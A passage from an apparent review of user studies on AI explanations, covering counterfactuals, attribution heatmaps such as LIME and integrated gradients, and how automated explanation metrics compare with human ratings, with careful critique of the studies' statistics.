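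The differences between the types of explanation were not significant, although intervals are called clearly superior in the abstract. The p-value implies that the effect of point counterfactuals could plausibly range from a reduction of 0.26 standard deviations to an increase of 0.01, and the result for intervals lies well inside that range. In this experiment, intervals did better than giving people no explanation, but they were not shown to do better than point counterfactuals.

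The first 20 rounds also probably did not measure understanding, because participants could see the model's prediction and reduce the error just by copying it more closely. In the next 20 rounds, participants had to predict the model's output before they saw it, and no group did significantly better than another. In the final rounds, they could let the model answer for them. The interval group did so more often than the control group, but only when the description of the house was complete. These results suggest that intervals made people rely on the model more, but there is little sign that people understood it better.

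### Why the results on single counterfactuals conflict

Warren and colleagues found a benefit from single-point counterfactuals and Röber and colleagues could not confirm one, but their tasks were very different. In Warren's drink-driving app, every counterfactual changed one of five features and reversed a yes-or-no verdict, so seeing 40 of them could give people a rough idea of where the limit lies. Röber's house-price model had ten features and no such limit to learn.

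The number of features alone could matter a lot for how well people learn to predict a model. According to *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, participants in an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not of one with eight. A house-price model with ten features may be too hard to learn in 40 rounds, even with a good explanation.

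Sample size doesn't obviously explain the conflict. Warren and colleagues calculated that 126 people would give them a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and they recruited 127. Röber and colleagues had more people, but they divided them among four groups instead of three, and estimates of house prices vary widely. The two effect sizes also aren't directly comparable. The effect of 0.6 is relative to the spread in people's average accuracy over many answers, while the effect of 0.12 is relative to the spread in single estimates, which is usually much larger, so the second effect isn't necessarily smaller.

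Other evidence is also mixed. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* cites two later experiments by Warren's team, with over 330 participants, in which counterfactuals improved accuracy more than causal explanations or no explanation did. But the insulin experiment found no gain in accuracy. Single counterfactuals probably help a little when there are few features and a clear threshold. The house-price result is too imprecise to show that they fail elsewhere.

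Citations have made the evidence look stronger than it is. In the drink-driving experiment, the difference between counterfactual and causal explanations was only 2.2 percentage points and not significant, but Delaney and colleagues write that counterfactuals did better than causal explanations.

Attribution scores have also done little to help people predict a model's output. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* describes an experiment in which people used image heatmaps to choose the best of several models or to predict what a model would do with a changed input. The second task, called counterfactual simulation, is close to testing whether people can use a heatmap to predict the effect of an edit. The researchers found no significant improvement on these tasks with heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, or from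 Grad-CAM.

The experiment found no improvement even with an artificial heatmap designed to point to the answer, so poor attribution methods can't be the whole explanation. Either people didn't know how to use a heatmap to predict the effect of an edit, or the experiment was not sensitive enough to detect an improvement.

### Editing a text with and without scores

*Explain, Edit, and Understand*, by Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, reports the closest human test of whether attribution scores predict the effect of edits. Participants could change a word with a high score, and the model's new output showed whether they had been right to do so. The result doesn't depend on whether they liked the explanation or found it sensible. They also made their own edits, rather than having a program delete words.

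The models had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People do this with about 60% accuracy, only slightly better than chance, so participants had few useful intuitions. BERT reached 89.8% and a simple linear model 87.8%. Participants first guessed the model's prediction, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in its prediction. They could rephrase sentences and change irrelevant details, such as "My husband and I" to "We", but could not change the experience the review described.

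Each person worked on 20 training reviews with highlighted words and 10 test reviews without them. After every edit, the program updated the model's confidence and, in the training rounds, the highlighting. The control group saw no highlighting at any stage. There were about 25 people in each group, and these are the results for BERT:

| Help in the training rounds | Verdicts reversed, training | Verdicts reversed, test | Fall in confidence, training | Fall in confidence, test |
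|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% | 10.7 points | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 points | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% | 16.5 points | 10.4 points |
| Weights of a linear imitation of BERT | 32.2% | 21.3% | 22.6 points | 14.9 points |
| The same, plus a list of 40 words | 40.6% | 31.6% | 29.9 points | 23.6 points |

The training rounds test the scores better, because an attribution score describes only the review it was computed for. In those rounds, integrated gradients increased reversed verdicts by an estimated 9 percentage points or so, though the evidence is not strong (the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 16.9).

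LIME did not help participants, although they followed its highlights more often than those from integrated gradients, which helped more. When participants first replaced a word, they chose one of the top fifth of highlighted words 67% of the time with LIME, compared with 51% for integrated gradients. LIME may have failed to help because it computes its scores from copies of the text with many words missing, while participants changed only a few words in an otherwise complete review.

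The results for the linear model show that people can use accurate scores. The model's word weights measure almost exactly how its output depends on each word, and participants who saw them reversed 36.7% of its verdicts in training, compared with 8.2% in the control group. LIME therefore probably failed because of its scores for BERT rather than because people can't use highlighting. The results also suggest that people may find a heatmap more useful when they can try out edits than when they have to predict the effect in their heads.

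Without the highlighting, most of the gains disappeared. Neither LIME nor integrated gradients improved results on the test reviews. For the linear model, the text reports a significant extra fall in confidence of about 3 points, but the table marks it as significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.0. None of the explanations made people better at guessing the model's verdict, but people made these guesses before seeing any highlighting. With BERT, every group guessed correctly 56 to 61% of the time.

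Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT on 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88% of them. Participants who saw the linear model's word weights and its 20 strongest words for each verdict were the only group that clearly outperformed the control group in the test rounds. They had learned something about hotel reviews in general, which a heatmap of a single review is not meant to teach.

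A word's weight in a linear model stays fixed when someone deletes another word, whereas the scores from LIME and integrated gradients can change after every edit. The scores that helped people most were therefore the ones that never changed, but this doesn't show that fixed scores are better for users, because the imitation also drew on thousands of reviews. No group saw integrated gradients with the original highlighting frozen, so the experiment can't show whether recomputing the scores helped.

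### Counterfactuals that people make themselves

Delaney and colleagues asked people to produce counterfactual explanations themselves, reversing the usual procedure. They trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits and selected 50 that it had misclassified. Participants learned, for instance, that the network had mistaken a 5 for a 3, and then added or erased pixels to help it recognize the 5. The 42 participants were all computer science students, and half were told to make the smallest possible changes. Four existing methods also generated counterfactuals for the same images.

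People changed the images much more than three of the four methods did, even when told to change as little as possible. The exception was Revise, which generates a new image with a separate network. Its changes, added up over all pixels, were even larger than people's.

The network also gave the correct digit a higher average probability for the human versions (0.94) than for those of the four methods (0.33 to 0.66), measured with parts of the network randomly switched off. In a pilot with five people and 30 doodles, participants added recognizable parts, such as rotor blades on a helicopter that the network had classified as a mushroom. The automated methods mostly made pixel changes too small to see.

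This is good evidence that people and algorithms produce different counterfactuals. Delaney and colleagues also say that people prefer the larger, more typical ones, but nobody in the experiment chose between explanations. The instructions asked participants to help a program, and drawing a clearer 5 is a sensible way to do that, but it may not be the best way to explain an error. Participants also couldn't query the network, so they couldn't find the smallest change that would be enough.

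The researchers averaged all the participants' drawings to get a single human counterfactual per image. Averaging smooths out individual quirks, so it may have made the human versions look more typical of their class than most of the drawings were, and so exaggerated that difference. It can't explain the larger changes, because an average drawing is never farther from the original than the individual drawings are on average.

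Most other experiments on images are too small to settle much. Delaney and colleagues review one by Goyal and colleagues in which 26 people classified birds. Accuracy was 77.8% with counterfactual explanations and 71.1% without them, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. Akula and colleagues divided 20 experts among ten groups, so each method's result came from two people who saw five images each.

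The largest of these experiments, by Carrie Cai and colleagues, had 1,150 participants draw objects for a network to recognize. When the network failed to recognize a drawing, seeing examples from the correct class improved participants' self-rated understanding of the system, but seeing similar drawings from other classes did not. The drawings from other classes work as counterfactuals, though participants could see examples from several of these classes at once, which may have confused them.

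### Automated metrics and human ratings

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues compared human ratings with seven computed metrics, such as how many features a counterfactual changes. They generated 85 counterfactuals for models that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimate obesity levels, or detect heart disease. Each participant rated 12 of them on five questions, including whether the explanation was understandable, plausible and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings, which the researchers averaged into one quality score.

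Across all 85 counterfactuals, only one metric correlated significantly with this score (0.31). It measures how much closer the edited case is to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six metrics had correlations below 0.1 in absolute value. One of these six uses SHAP to measure how much of the top five features' importance belongs to the features that the counterfactual changes. Changing the features with the highest attribution scores therefore had almost no relation to how good people found the explanation.

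The correlations differed between datasets. For mushrooms, four metrics correlated negatively with several of the ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, three metrics correlated positively, between 0.37 and 0.52, and for heart disease no correlations were significant. Some of these differences may be due to chance. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It also tested 126 correlations within the datasets, and about six of them would look significant even if no metric were related to any rating.

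The direction of these weak correlations is uncertain too. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred mushroom explanations with fewer and smaller changes. But participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing it. Low numbers probably still mean good ratings, because understandability had the lowest average (1.87, compared with 2.12 to 2.20 for the other questions) and got by far the best ratings in the survey by Domnich and colleagues. If the correlations use the same numbers, people preferred mushroom explanations with more changes, and the one metric that correlated with ratings overall was associated with worse ratings.

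Combining the metrics didn't help. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and on average each kind predicted ratings less accurately than guessing the average rating every time. This evidence is limited, because a model with up to seven inputs can't learn much from 30 examples. Participants also agreed little with one another, which limits how well any metric could match their ratings.

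One reason for such disagreement is that people find different changes difficult. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues asked people to imagine that a bank had refused them a loan and to choose between two sets of changes that would get it approved. The usual measure of closeness adds up the changes, each divided by the range of its feature. They give each feature i a weight as well:

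$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

A large weight means that the person would find that feature hard to change. In a pilot with 20 people, the researchers set the weights themselves and included only pairs in which one option was closer by weighted distance and the other by unweighted distance. Participants preferred the option that was closer by unweighted distance in about 64% of cases. The paper presents this as a low success rate for unweighted distance, but given how the pairs were chosen, it mainly shows that the researchers' weights were worse than no weights. It doesn't show how often unweighted distance matches people's choices in general.

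In the main experiment, researchers estimated personal weights from 25 choices by each of 41 participants, then gave the same people 15 new pairs in a second session. Participants chose the option favored by their own weights 80% of the time, again on pairs where ordinary closeness favored the other option. This is convincing evidence that closeness means something different to each person, at least for imaginary loans and a small decision tree. Rounding the numbers made no difference, and people chose an income of $5,500 over $5,257.29 no more often than chance.

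Many participants also had limits beyond which they rejected a change. One would not consider raising a credit score above 780, because that would take years of on-time payments. Choudhury and colleagues therefore propose first discarding options that exceed a person's limits and then choosing the closest remaining one by personal weights. They report that this rule correctly predicts 27 of 32 choices (84%), but those choices come from the same data that suggested the rule. Both options in each case were within the person's limits, so the cases test only the weights. With so few cases, the result is also compatible with the 80% accuracy already obtained with the weights.

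Domnich and colleagues tried to replace the human raters with models instead of improving the metrics. They collected ratings of 30 written scenarios on eight criteria, such as feasibility, trust and fairness, and sorted the averages into low, medium and high. GPT-4 chose the right level 63% of the time without special training. Their best trained models reached 85%, but they had already seen the same scenarios with ratings on other criteria. This made the test easier because most of the criteria were strongly correlated. On six scenarios new to the models, the best one reached 81%.

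The results differed widely between criteria. On the new scenarios, the best model was right every time about understandability and fairness, but only half the time about trust, no better than before training. Trust meant whether people believed the suggested changes would lead to the desired outcome. A developer could use such a model to discard obviously poor explanations, but six scenarios are too few to show that it would rank good ones correctly.

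Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the deletion curve, the usual automated measure for attribution scores, with the opinions of machine learning practitioners. Their methods score phrases by how much removing them affects the network's summary. One version measures how much less probable the original summary becomes, while another measures how similar in meaning the new summary is to the original. Based on the deletion results, the researchers recommended using probabilities whenever they are available. But 57% of the practitioners thought the similarity version explained the summary more faithfully, while 35% chose the probability version.

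Two ways of choosing which phrases to remove, a variant of LIME and an approximation of Shapley values, had almost equal areas under the curve on the same network and collection of articles (13.6 and 13.8, where higher is better). The practitioners still rated the LIME variant significantly higher for both faithfulness and preference.

These disagreements don't show that the deletion test is wrong. As Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge, the practitioners judged how well a method seemed to explain the summary, not necessarily how faithful it was. The practitioners saw the article, the summary and the highlighting, but not what happened to the summary when a highlighted phrase was deleted. If they could have deleted phrases themselves, as people could in the hotel review experiment, their judgments would have been much better evidence about faithfulness.
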